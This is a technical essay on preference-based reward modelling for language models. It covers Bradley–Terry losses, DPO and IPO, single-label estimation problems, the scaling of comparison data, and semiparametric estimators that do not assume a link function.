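The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, it reads the prompt and an answer, and converts its internal representation of the final token (the last word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score. Write d for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chosen answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

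loss = ln(1 + e^(−d))

Training adjusts the network's weights, a small batch of comparisons at a time, to reduce the average loss. Adding the same number to the scores of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores, just as the commuter's choices revealed only the differences between her values. Developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

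*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing chatbots. The Arena data it describes had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average, which is plenty to estimate 130 scores. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N ln N comparisons.

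When each pair is labelled only once, the network has to estimate choice frequencies across similar pairs, which it does by giving similar answers similar scores. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs on different topics. In each pair, one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, and people choose the cited answer in 80 of them. A network that can detect only the citation will fit these labels best with a score gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39. But a network that can tell all 100 pairs apart can fit every label, with a huge gap in favour of the citation in 80 pairs and a huge gap against it in the other 20.

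Economists who smooth choice frequencies across similar states face the same problem, but they choose which states count as similar. In a reward model, similarity depends on what the network learned earlier from other text, which is much harder to inspect. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated score gaps converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward is a smooth function of the network's representation of the text. The guarantee doesn't apply if that representation leaves out something people care about.

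Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models on Skywork80K, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a larger reward model rather than by people. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect that in many practical settings each pair will have one label, or at most a few, while the networks can have billions of adjustable weights.

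With one label per pair, nobody can measure how often judges agree. Agreement can be low even when most labels are right. If the true score gaps follow a normal distribution and two-thirds of labels match the true order, two judges who label the same pair will agree only about 58% of the time.

### Why one label implies an infinite gap

When people split 80–20 on a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39. When a pair has only one label, or several that all agree, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. This is the zero-count problem again, but here one option in almost every pair was never chosen.

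The final gap depends on when training stops. If each unit of training widens the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss, a gap that starts at zero grows to d after t units, where e^d + d = t + 1.

| Units of training | Score gap | Implied chance that the chosen answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% |

Every row comes from the same single label. Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores or weights, stops the growth, but then the penalty determines the gap. If the penalty is 0.1 times half the squared gap, the gap settles at 1.6. With a factor of 0.01 it settles at 3.4, and with 0.001 at 5.2.

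A few extra judges don't solve this. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three judges will be unanimous 52% of the time, and five judges 33% of the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that the size of the gaps between scores often doesn't matter, because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is true when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several finished answers, since the pick depends only on the order. But training a language model on the scores usually means raising their average, which depends on the size of the gaps.

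Suppose a more confident style of writing scores 1 higher than a plain style in nine answers out of ten, but the tenth answer contains dangerous advice and scores g lower. Switching to the confident style changes the average score by

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × g

which is positive whenever g is below 9. If every judge rejected the dangerous answers, the labels show only that g is positive. Using the gaps in the table, the confident style gains 0.21 on average after 1,000 units of training and loses 0.02 after 10,000. Whether the language model learns to give dangerous advice would then depend on how long somebody trained the reward model.

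### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It relies on an inversion much like Hotz and Miller's. Suppose a language model maximises its average reward minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best probability for an answer y is then proportional to

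π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

where π_start(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y. This is a softmax weighted by the starting probabilities, so the reward gap between two answers follows from the trained model's probabilities π:

r(y) − r(y′) = τ ln[π(y)/π_start(y)] − τ ln[π(y′)/π_start(y′)]

DPO replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss with the right-hand side, and adjusts the language model's probabilities until they fit the labels.

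Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that the loss produces an infinite reward gap when one answer always wins. The model's probability of writing the other answer then falls to zero. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is supposed to prevent such extremes, but no finite penalty weight τ can offset an infinite gap. The same happens if people prefer an answer only 80% of the time but the few recorded labels all happen to favor it.

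Azar and colleagues suggest that separate reward models suffer less from this because developers regularise them, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO loses that protection when it drops the reward model. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the choice probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Write h for the log-ratio gap, which is the right-hand side of the last formula divided by τ. The loss for each comparison is

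(h − 1/(2τ))²

and it is smallest at a finite gap. For a pair that people have judged many times, with a share p preferring the first answer, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2τ). Moving from 80% to 100% agreement therefore raises h from 60% of its maximum to the maximum, where the log-odds would go from 1.39 to infinity.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and people always prefer the first. DPO pushes the first answer's probability to 100%, whatever τ is. IPO raises it to 51% if τ is 10, to 62% if τ is 1 and to 99% if τ is 0.1, so the developer can control how far the model moves by choosing τ. Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three possible answers and one label per pair, but they didn't test it on language models.

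Later work supports their explanation of the problem more clearly than their solution. Fisch and colleagues show that DPO's loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by making both answers very unlikely, as long as the rejected one is far less likely than the chosen one, and moving the remaining probability to answers that nobody compared. They propose first training a reward model with the usual regularisation, then training the language model to match the finite differences between its rewards. This performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and better than both DPO and IPO when the data were biased.

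A finite target can also be too small to reverse the starting model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO moves the log-ratio a fixed distance from its value in the starting model. If the starting model is 100 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and τ is 0.5, a perfectly trained model will still be 37 times as likely to do so.

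DPO and IPO can both go wrong when some pairs of answers are compared more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) simulated three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model had one adjustable number, which could make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. With 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and 5 of each other pair, both methods made the second answer, which was the best, the least likely of the three. With 10 comparisons of each pair, neither did. Large networks are much less rigid, but they also use the same weights to score different answers, so frequent comparisons of some answers can distort the scores of answers that people rarely compare.

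In ordinary use, the choice between the two losses seems to matter little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found IPO ahead of DPO by 52.2% to 49.1% in one set of tests, but behind by 81.4% to 83.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers usually stop training long before any probability reaches zero, which may explain why a flaw in the result of fully minimizing the loss has so little effect on average performance. But these averages wouldn't reveal a problem confined to a few answers.

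### Comparing two answers through a third

Most pairs of answers never meet in a comparison at all, so their score gap comes from a chain of other comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model the gap between answers i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j. Adding gaps means multiplying odds. If i beats k with probability a, and k beats j with probability b, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + (1−a)(1−b)/(ab))

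*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses this formula to show that a tiny change in one probability can greatly change another. In its example, k beats j 2% of the time, or odds of 1 to 49.

| P(i beats k) | Odds of i over k | P(i beats j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 32 | 0.40 |
| 0.9801 | 49 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.995 |

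Answers i and j both have very lopsided records against k, and the comparison between them depends on which record is more lopsided. At a = 0.99, a small change in a changes P(i beats j) by about 22 times as much. (For the last row, the paper prints 0.96, and 0.95 elsewhere, but its formula gives 0.995.)

Win rates of 0.9801 and 0.9999 are hard to tell apart from data. An answer with a true win rate of 98.01% has a 13% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons. A single label can't distinguish the two rates at all, and the last two rows of the training-time table show that longer training alone would move the gap between i and k across much of this range.

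Comparing i with j directly is far more efficient than comparing each with a third option, k, that almost always loses to both. Suppose i is chosen over k in 99% of 1,000 comparisons, and k is chosen over j in 2% of another 1,000. The standard error of the estimated gap between i and j is then 0.39. About 30 direct comparisons of i with j would give the same precision.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit and arises for any smooth, symmetric link function that approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. But strong sensitivity requires probabilities near 0 or 1. If every combination of a and b were equally likely, then in 7% of cases P(i beats j) would change more than twice as fast as a, and in 0.3% it would change more than ten times as fast.

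To test whether trained language models behave this way, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first animal with the third. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times which of those two it preferred. A fairly small change in the training data could shift the result from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it.

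Some of the swings occurred where the formula does not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may be among the causes. The experiment therefore shows that preferences nobody trained directly can be unstable, but it is weaker evidence that multiplying odds causes the instability. A real dataset also connects any two answers through many chains of comparisons, and the network adds more by treating some answers as similar, so one extreme probability will rarely decide a comparison alone. I worry most about answers that lose nearly all their comparisons, such as two kinds of dangerous advice, because every chain that reaches them includes an extreme probability.

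One proposal is to ask people to rank three or more answers at once. The probability of a whole ranking is provably less sensitive than that of a single pair, partly because whole rankings have smaller probabilities to begin with. A more practical advantage is that a ranking of i, j and k includes a direct comparison of i with j.

### How much do more labels help?

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues measured the value of extra comparisons. They needed known true rewards, so they used the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 600 answers, arranged them in 300 pairs and had the large model label each pair once. They then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and scored the chosen answers with the large model.

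The improvement over an average answer grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add about three-quarters as much as the first.

The square root of a logarithm arises because choosing an answer resembles picking the highest of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most σ√(2 ln(2M)) better than a typical one. This limit holds even with perfect labels. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve was indistinguishable in the data from one proportional to ln M, but both fitted far better than curves proportional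 to M or √M.

In a second set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy by drawing them at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% contradicted the true order. The improvement still grew in roughly the same way, although the fit was a little looser.

This is reassuring about random errors, but the experiment favoured the reward models in other ways. The errors were independent and followed the assumed link function exactly, which people's errors may not do. Each increase in M also added new prompts, so the result doesn't show what happens if a developer collects more labels on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues also reported, for each reward model, the number of candidate answers that worked best according to the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't know.

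*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that random errors in the training labels do limited damage to accuracy. When half of the labels were random, the reward model ranked answers correctly 75.7% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and scored 62.9% on the harder RM-Bench. When all of the labels were random, the figures were 53.2% and 45.2%.

Accuracy holds up because random labels, like the occasional mistakes considered earlier, shrink the inferred gap without reversing it. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time and half the labels are random, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85. A benchmark that counts only correct rankings doesn't measure this change.

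It also cannot detect the opposite error, overconfidence. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained translation models with DPO on pairs that had a clear winner, then tested them on pairs of equally good translations. The models overwhelmingly assigned probabilities near 0 or 1 to these ties. Including tied pairs in the training data moved the estimates towards 0.5.

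Even the rankings are less reliable than scores on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, suggest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench but only 57% to 60% on three other benchmarks. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known contamination (test material in the training data).

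### Rare but serious behaviour

Suppose a language model gives a certain kind of dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000. A dataset of 80,000 comparisons contains 160,000 answers, so we would expect about 16 examples. If the advice appears in one answer out of a million, the dataset will probably contain none.

Searching for high-scoring answers can turn up rare ones more often than they appeared in the training data. If a developer picks the best of 8,192 answers to each prompt, a kind of answer that occurs once in 10,000 will be among the candidates for 56% of prompts. If the reward model scores that kind too highly, the developer will select it repeatedly. Training a language model on the scores has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

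Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of error gets worse on unfamiliar prompts. They used several kinds of reward model to pick the best of up to 405 answers, and for some models the quality of the chosen answers fell as the number of candidates rose. Their own method trains one network to predict both which answer people chose and how they rated qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It did better than the methods they compared it with, probably because an answer that benefits from a flaw in one score is less likely to do well on all of them. But they used another reward model to judge quality, so they would have missed any flaw it shared with the models they tested.

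Some evidence about dangers that do appear in the data is encouraging. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except entirely random labels. Judges and networks seem to detect familiar kinds of harm easily. But detecting that a dangerous answer is worse than a safe one doesn't show how much worse it is, and the average in the confident-style example depended on the size of that difference.

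### Collecting more informative comparisons

Developers can measure a gap by asking several people about the same pair, but this takes many labels. If the true split is 80–20, ten labels give a standard error of 0.79 for a gap of 1.39, and reducing the error to 0.25 takes 100 labels. Repeated labels are more useful for checking the reward model's predictions. A developer could collect ten labels for each of a few hundred pairs and see whether answers with a predicted win rate of 80% actually win that often. If they win only 65% of the time, the model's gaps are too large and training should have stopped earlier.

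Training on quality labels as well as choices can also help. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the reward model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of ratings instead of producing one unlimited score, so the gap between two answers can't exceed the length of the rating scale. Some training answers are also labelled good, normal or bad. Without these labels, a single comparison still pushes the chosen answer towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. The labels give the ratings a fixed meaning, but they hardly affected accuracy. The average over four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size.

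Response times could show how strong a preference is when choices can't. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The choice probabilities follow the logit rule, and the average decision time for a value gap of d, relative to the time for two equally good options, is (2/d) × (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1). Gaps of 10 and 20 both produce the same choice practically every time, but the decision takes 20% of the baseline time for a gap of 10 and 10% for a gap of 20. This method is more promising for pictures or short phrases than for long answers, where people spend most of the time reading.

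The choice of pairs also matters. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality, because the gap is hard to estimate when the choice probability is close to 0 or 1. They also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, partly because those tend to differ more in quality, so judges label them correctly more often. When the gap is wide, a single label is more reliable evidence of which answer is better, but it provides less information about the size of the gap.

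When the data don't show how much worse a dangerous answer is than a harmless one, a chain of close pairs can supply the size of the gap. Suppose a developer arranges nine answers from harmless to very dangerous, so that people prefer each one to the next about 75% of the time. Each step is a gap of 1.10 in log-odds, and the eight steps add up to 8.8. With 100 comparisons per step, or 800 in total, the standard error of the whole gap is 0.65. If the developer instead used all 800 comparisons on the two ends of the chain, the dangerous answer would probably never win, and the data would give no upper limit on the gap. Judges can make all of these comparisons without anyone acting on the advice.

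The chain also depends less on the assumed distribution of the shocks. If one unit is the gap that produces a 75% choice, eight such steps add up to 8 units under any link function. A direct win rate of 99.985% would mean a gap of 8 units with logistic shocks but only 5.4 with normal ones. The chain still requires people to be equally noisy at every step, which may be a poor assumption if they find it harder to compare two dangerous answers than two harmless ones.

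## Can preferences guide training without a known link function?

A chain of close comparisons makes an estimated gap depend less on the link function, but developers still have to assume a link when they train a reward model in the usual way. They normally choose the logistic for convenience. To avoid relying on it, they can use only the order of the scores, or estimate the link and the rewards from the same comparisons.

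### Uses that need only the order

Picking the best of several finished answers depends only on the order of their rewards, so any increasing transformation, such as squaring rewards that are never negative, leaves the choice the same.

Transforming the rewards can change which version of a chatbot has the higher average over prompts, even if the transformation preserves the order of the rewards. Suppose one version earns true rewards of 5 and 5 on two prompts, while another earns 1 and 8. The first version has the higher average, at 5 against 4.5. If the rewards are squared, the second has the higher average, at 32.5 against 25.

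The size of the gaps also matters when a developer limits how far training can move a model from its starting point. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of three answers, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the developer allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27. The table shows how often the trained model writes each answer.

| Scores used in training | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Average true reward |
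|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 |
| 0, 1.8, 2 | 4% | 42% | 54% | 1.50 |

Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, because the limit on divergence determines how far the model moves. The scores in the last row have the right order but the wrong spacing, so the model writes the middle answer too often.

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model as a way of ranking answers. They assume only that judges pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in quality grows. Both the logistic and the normal link satisfy this assumption.

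If only the order of the answers matters, other models can do the same job. Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and they use the log-odds of winning as the score. For example, if answers with true rewards of 0, 2 and 10 meet each other equally often under the logistic link, the gaps between their scores are 2.5 and 8.8 instead of 2 and 8, but the order is right. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs and found the classifier an effective alternative.

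Later experiments show that order isn't enough for every kind of training. For *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), researchers took a known true reward, moved the scores of different answers closer together without changing their ranking, and used it to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The language model did worse than when it was trained with some reward models that made ranking mistakes but separated the answers more clearly. This kind of training uses differences between the scores of sampled answers, so small differences produce small steps. A developer can compensate with larger steps if all the gaps shrink by the same factor, but not if some shrink more than others. The finding doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, whose claim is about methods that sample several answers and pick one.

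Other researchers have kept the Bradley–Terry model and added to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores are close to the true ones on average, its predicted choice probabilities are accurate, which supports training on ratings alongside choices. Accurate choice probabilities don't guarantee accurate scores when the gaps between answers' scores are large, because all large gaps predict nearly the same choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a model that gives each answer a probability distribution over quality instead of a single score.

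### When Bradley–Terry gets the order right

A Bradley–Terry model can rank items correctly even if the true link isn't logistic. Suppose every pair of items is compared equally often and the same increasing link applies to all pairs. A better item then beats any third item more often than a worse one does, so it wins more often overall. When comparisons are balanced like this, the fitted scores rank items by total wins, so their order is correct.

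Uneven comparisons remove this protection. Suppose the shocks are normal, and people choose A over C 99% of the time, B over D 90% of the time and D over C 90% of the time. They never compare any other pair. In units where a 75% choice means a gap of 1, the two links give these results:

| Link | A's gap over C | B's gap over C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (true) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 4.0 |

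The Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, but people would choose B over A 59% of the time. Reward-model data are usually very uneven, because most answers appear in only one comparison.

### Estimating the link along with the policy

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains a language model on comparisons without assuming a particular link function. He assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another is some increasing function of the difference in their rewards, and that this function is the same for every prompt and pair of answers. He seeks the policy with the highest average reward, subject to a fixed limit on its divergence from the starting model.

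With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy π* is the softmax weighted by the starting probabilities that direct preference optimisation also uses. Rearranging it gives the reward of answer y to prompt x:

r(x,y) = τ ln[π*(y|x)/π_start(y|x)] + λ(x)

Here λ(x) is the same shift for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two answers, y and y′. The probability of choosing y is Ψ(t), where t is the log-ratio gap between the two answers under π* and Ψ is an unknown increasing function. Ψ absorbs the scale τ, which only stretches the curve horizontally. Economists call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the answers affect the choice only through one number, the index t. Direct preference optimisation is the version that assumes Ψ is logistic.

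A developer does not need to know τ or λ(x). Once they have learned the index up to its scale, they can find the policy that reaches the divergence limit by searching over a single number. This search requires prompts but no labels.

### Why a third answer helps

If each prompt had just two possible answers and we didn't know the link, we could recover only the order of the gaps in value between answers. This is because we could stretch the larger gaps, adjust the link to match, and fit the same choices equally well.

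A third answer rules this out, even though each judge still compares only two at a time. Suppose the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, so the gap between A and C is 2. Squaring the gaps gives 1, 1 and 4, but no set of scores can have those gaps, because 1 + 1 is not 4. Any allowed stretch m must satisfy m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b). If the gaps cover a continuous range, the only increasing functions with this property multiply every gap by the same number. The comparisons therefore determine the reward up to its scale and a shift for each prompt, which is all Kallus's policy requires.

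Song and colleagues give an example of comparisons with too little variation, in a related model of contests. In each contest, outside circumstances favour one side by between 2 and 5 units, while the difference in merit and the shock are both smaller than 1. The favoured side always wins, so the results provide no information about merit.

Kallus's guarantees also require *realisability* and *coverage*. Realisability means that the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the best policy. Coverage means that any two answers the starting model might give to a prompt have a reasonable chance of being compared, which holds if a developer samples both answers independently from that model. But rare dangerous answers also meet this condition, even if a real dataset contains hardly any of them, so a developer may learn little about such answers from a guarantee for large samples.

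### Three ways to fit the model

Kallus develops three estimators, and each has an ancestor in econometrics.

The *profiled* estimator resembles a method that Stephen Cosslett published in 1983. For each candidate policy, the estimator sorts the comparisons by their index and finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels. Where the share of wins falls as the index rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and uses their pooled share, so shares of 20%, 60%, 40% and 90% in equal-sized groups become 20%, 50%, 50% and 90%. It then chooses the policy whose curve fits best. Kallus proves that the estimator converges to the right policy but does not prove how quickly.

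Roger Klein and Richard Spady's 1993 estimator replaced the steps with a smooth curve. Kallus's *orthogonalised* estimator also averages the labels of comparisons with a similar index. Errors in the estimated curve affect its loss only through their squares, as with locally robust corrections for first-stage estimates. If the set of policies is simple and the curve is smooth enough, the error in the policy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. The loss is the same for an index and its negative, so a final check against the labels sets the sign.

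The *ranking* estimator, which builds on work by Aaron Han in 1987, avoids estimating the link at all. Write s for the index of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and consider two candidate policies with these values on three comparisons:

| Policy | Values of s | Labels it agrees with | Sums of two values | Positive sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, −1 | 2 of 3 | 5, 2, 1 | 3 of 3 |
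| Second | 1, 2, −3 | 2 of 3 | 3, −2, −1 | 1 of 3 |

Each policy's implied ranking conflicts with one label. The first policy's conflict is in a comparison where the implied gap is small, so it could easily be due to chance, but the second's is where the implied gap is largest. Counting positive sums favours the first policy. This version assumes a symmetric link, meaning that swapping the two answers swaps their probabilities.

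Avoiding the link weakens the guarantees. In one example with very flexible policies, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size for the orthogonalised estimator and with the twelfth root for the ranking one. Halving this bound would take about 16 times as much data for the first estimator and about 4,000 times as much for the second. Actual errors could be much smaller than these bounds.

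### Tests with known rewards

Kallus first tested the estimators on simulated data, with ten possible answers to each prompt. The experiment used 1,000 comparisons and was repeated 1,000 times. The true link was an average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions by an amount s. The table shows how often the simulated judges chose the better answer with no shift and with the largest shift.

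| True reward gap | s = 0 (logistic) | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% |

With the largest shift, judges almost ignore small gaps but notice large ones. When the link was logistic, all the methods did well, including direct preference optimisation, which got worse as the shift grew. The ranking estimator held up when the shift was small but also got worse as it grew. For practical training, Kallus replaces the count of positive sums with a smooth logistic loss, which brings back some dependence on the link. The profiled estimator performed less well overall but was hardly affected by the shift. The orthogonalised estimator did best throughout.

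Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. A larger reward model scored two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and he drew the labels at random from those scores using a shifted link. The main runs used only 100 batches of four comparisons, and he evaluated each trained model on 64 prompts from the same set. To keep training stable, he mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the links that the profiled and orthogonalised estimators used. In an earlier version of the paper, he described these two estimators as noisier and possibly unstable, and considered the ranking estimator a good balance of simplicity and robustness. The orthogonalised estimator's advantage in simulations is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform in large-scale training.

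### What does a Bradley–Terry score mean when the model is false?

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to people's votes. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, instead define each score directly as a function of the choice probabilities, so that it has a meaning even if no Bradley–Terry model fits. They consider three scores:

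- The *Borda score* is a chatbot's average win rate against the others.
- *Rank centrality* imagines a rater who keeps switching between chatbots, moving more often to those that beat the current one, and measures the share of time spent on each.
- The *Bradley–Terry projection* is the set of scores whose differences come closest, by least squares, to the log-odds for every pair. It equals the true Bradley–Terry scores if that model holds.

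Suppose chatbot B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 99.9% of the time and B beats C 85% of the time.

| Chatbot | Borda score | Rank centrality | Bradley–Terry projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 41% | 2.17 |
| B | 73% | 47% | 0.71 |
| C | 8% | 13% | −2.88 |

The projection ranks A first even though B beats A directly and has a higher average win rate. A's record against C causes this, because the difference between winning 99.9% and 85% of the time is small as a win rate but very large in log-odds.

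Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model, gives yet another result. When each pair is compared equally often, it ranks options by total wins and puts B 0.09 above A. So if the model is false, a Bradley–Terry score depends on the fitting method and, with maximum likelihood, also on how often each pair was compared.

Frauen and colleagues estimate all three scores by training a classifier to predict choices for each prompt, then applying the same kind of correction for first-stage errors as in the dynamic models. The correction gives more weight to pairs that people rarely judged. They tested it on simulated data with ties and 3,000 prompts. The table shows results before and after the correction.

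| Score | Error | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.10 → 0.05 | 15% → 97% |
| Rank centrality | 0.18 → 0.09 | 5% → 95% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 0.22 → 0.08 | 5% → 90% |

In a separate simulation, an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was the most accurate when that model was true, but the projection did better when the model was false.

They also applied the three scores to Chatbot Arena votes on 20 chatbots and 32,980 prompts. The rankings mostly agreed with a published one, and the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it the most. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this doesn't show which score is best. The method also has trouble with pairs that people rarely judge, and it can be biased if unrecorded factors related to people's preferences affect whether they vote.

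### The cost of a common link

Values are harder to estimate when the link is unknown. The three-option test showed that telling normal from logistic shocks can take thousands of comparisons. Training may not need to distinguish them, since links that are hard to tell apart often lead to similar policies. But fitting a flexible curve for the link can still add noise when the logistic was adequate.

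Kallus's method still assumes that the same link applies to every comparison. Suppose the better of two answers has a true advantage of 2 on each of two prompts, but judges are twice as noisy on the second. The choices on the second prompt then look exactly as they would if the advantage were 1 and the noise were the same as on the first. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and the best policy would write the better one 88% of the time on both prompts, the trained model will write it 94% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. Direct preference optimisation also treats the extra noise as a smaller advantage.

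Charles Manski's *maximum score* method, from 1975, allows the noise to differ between comparisons. It assumes only that people choose the better option more than half the time, and picks the reward that agrees with the most choices. This can reveal trade-offs if the reward has a simple form. For example, if most commuters will pay $2 but not $3 to save ten minutes, and time and money each have a constant value, ten minutes is worth between $2 and $3 to them. But the error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

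Neural networks can represent many different rewards that agree with the same majority choices. Kallus notes that maximum score could still train a language model towards a reward that ranks each pair of answers correctly, though the resulting policy may differ from the best one. He adds that replacing Manski's count of agreements with a smooth logistic loss gives direct preference optimisation.
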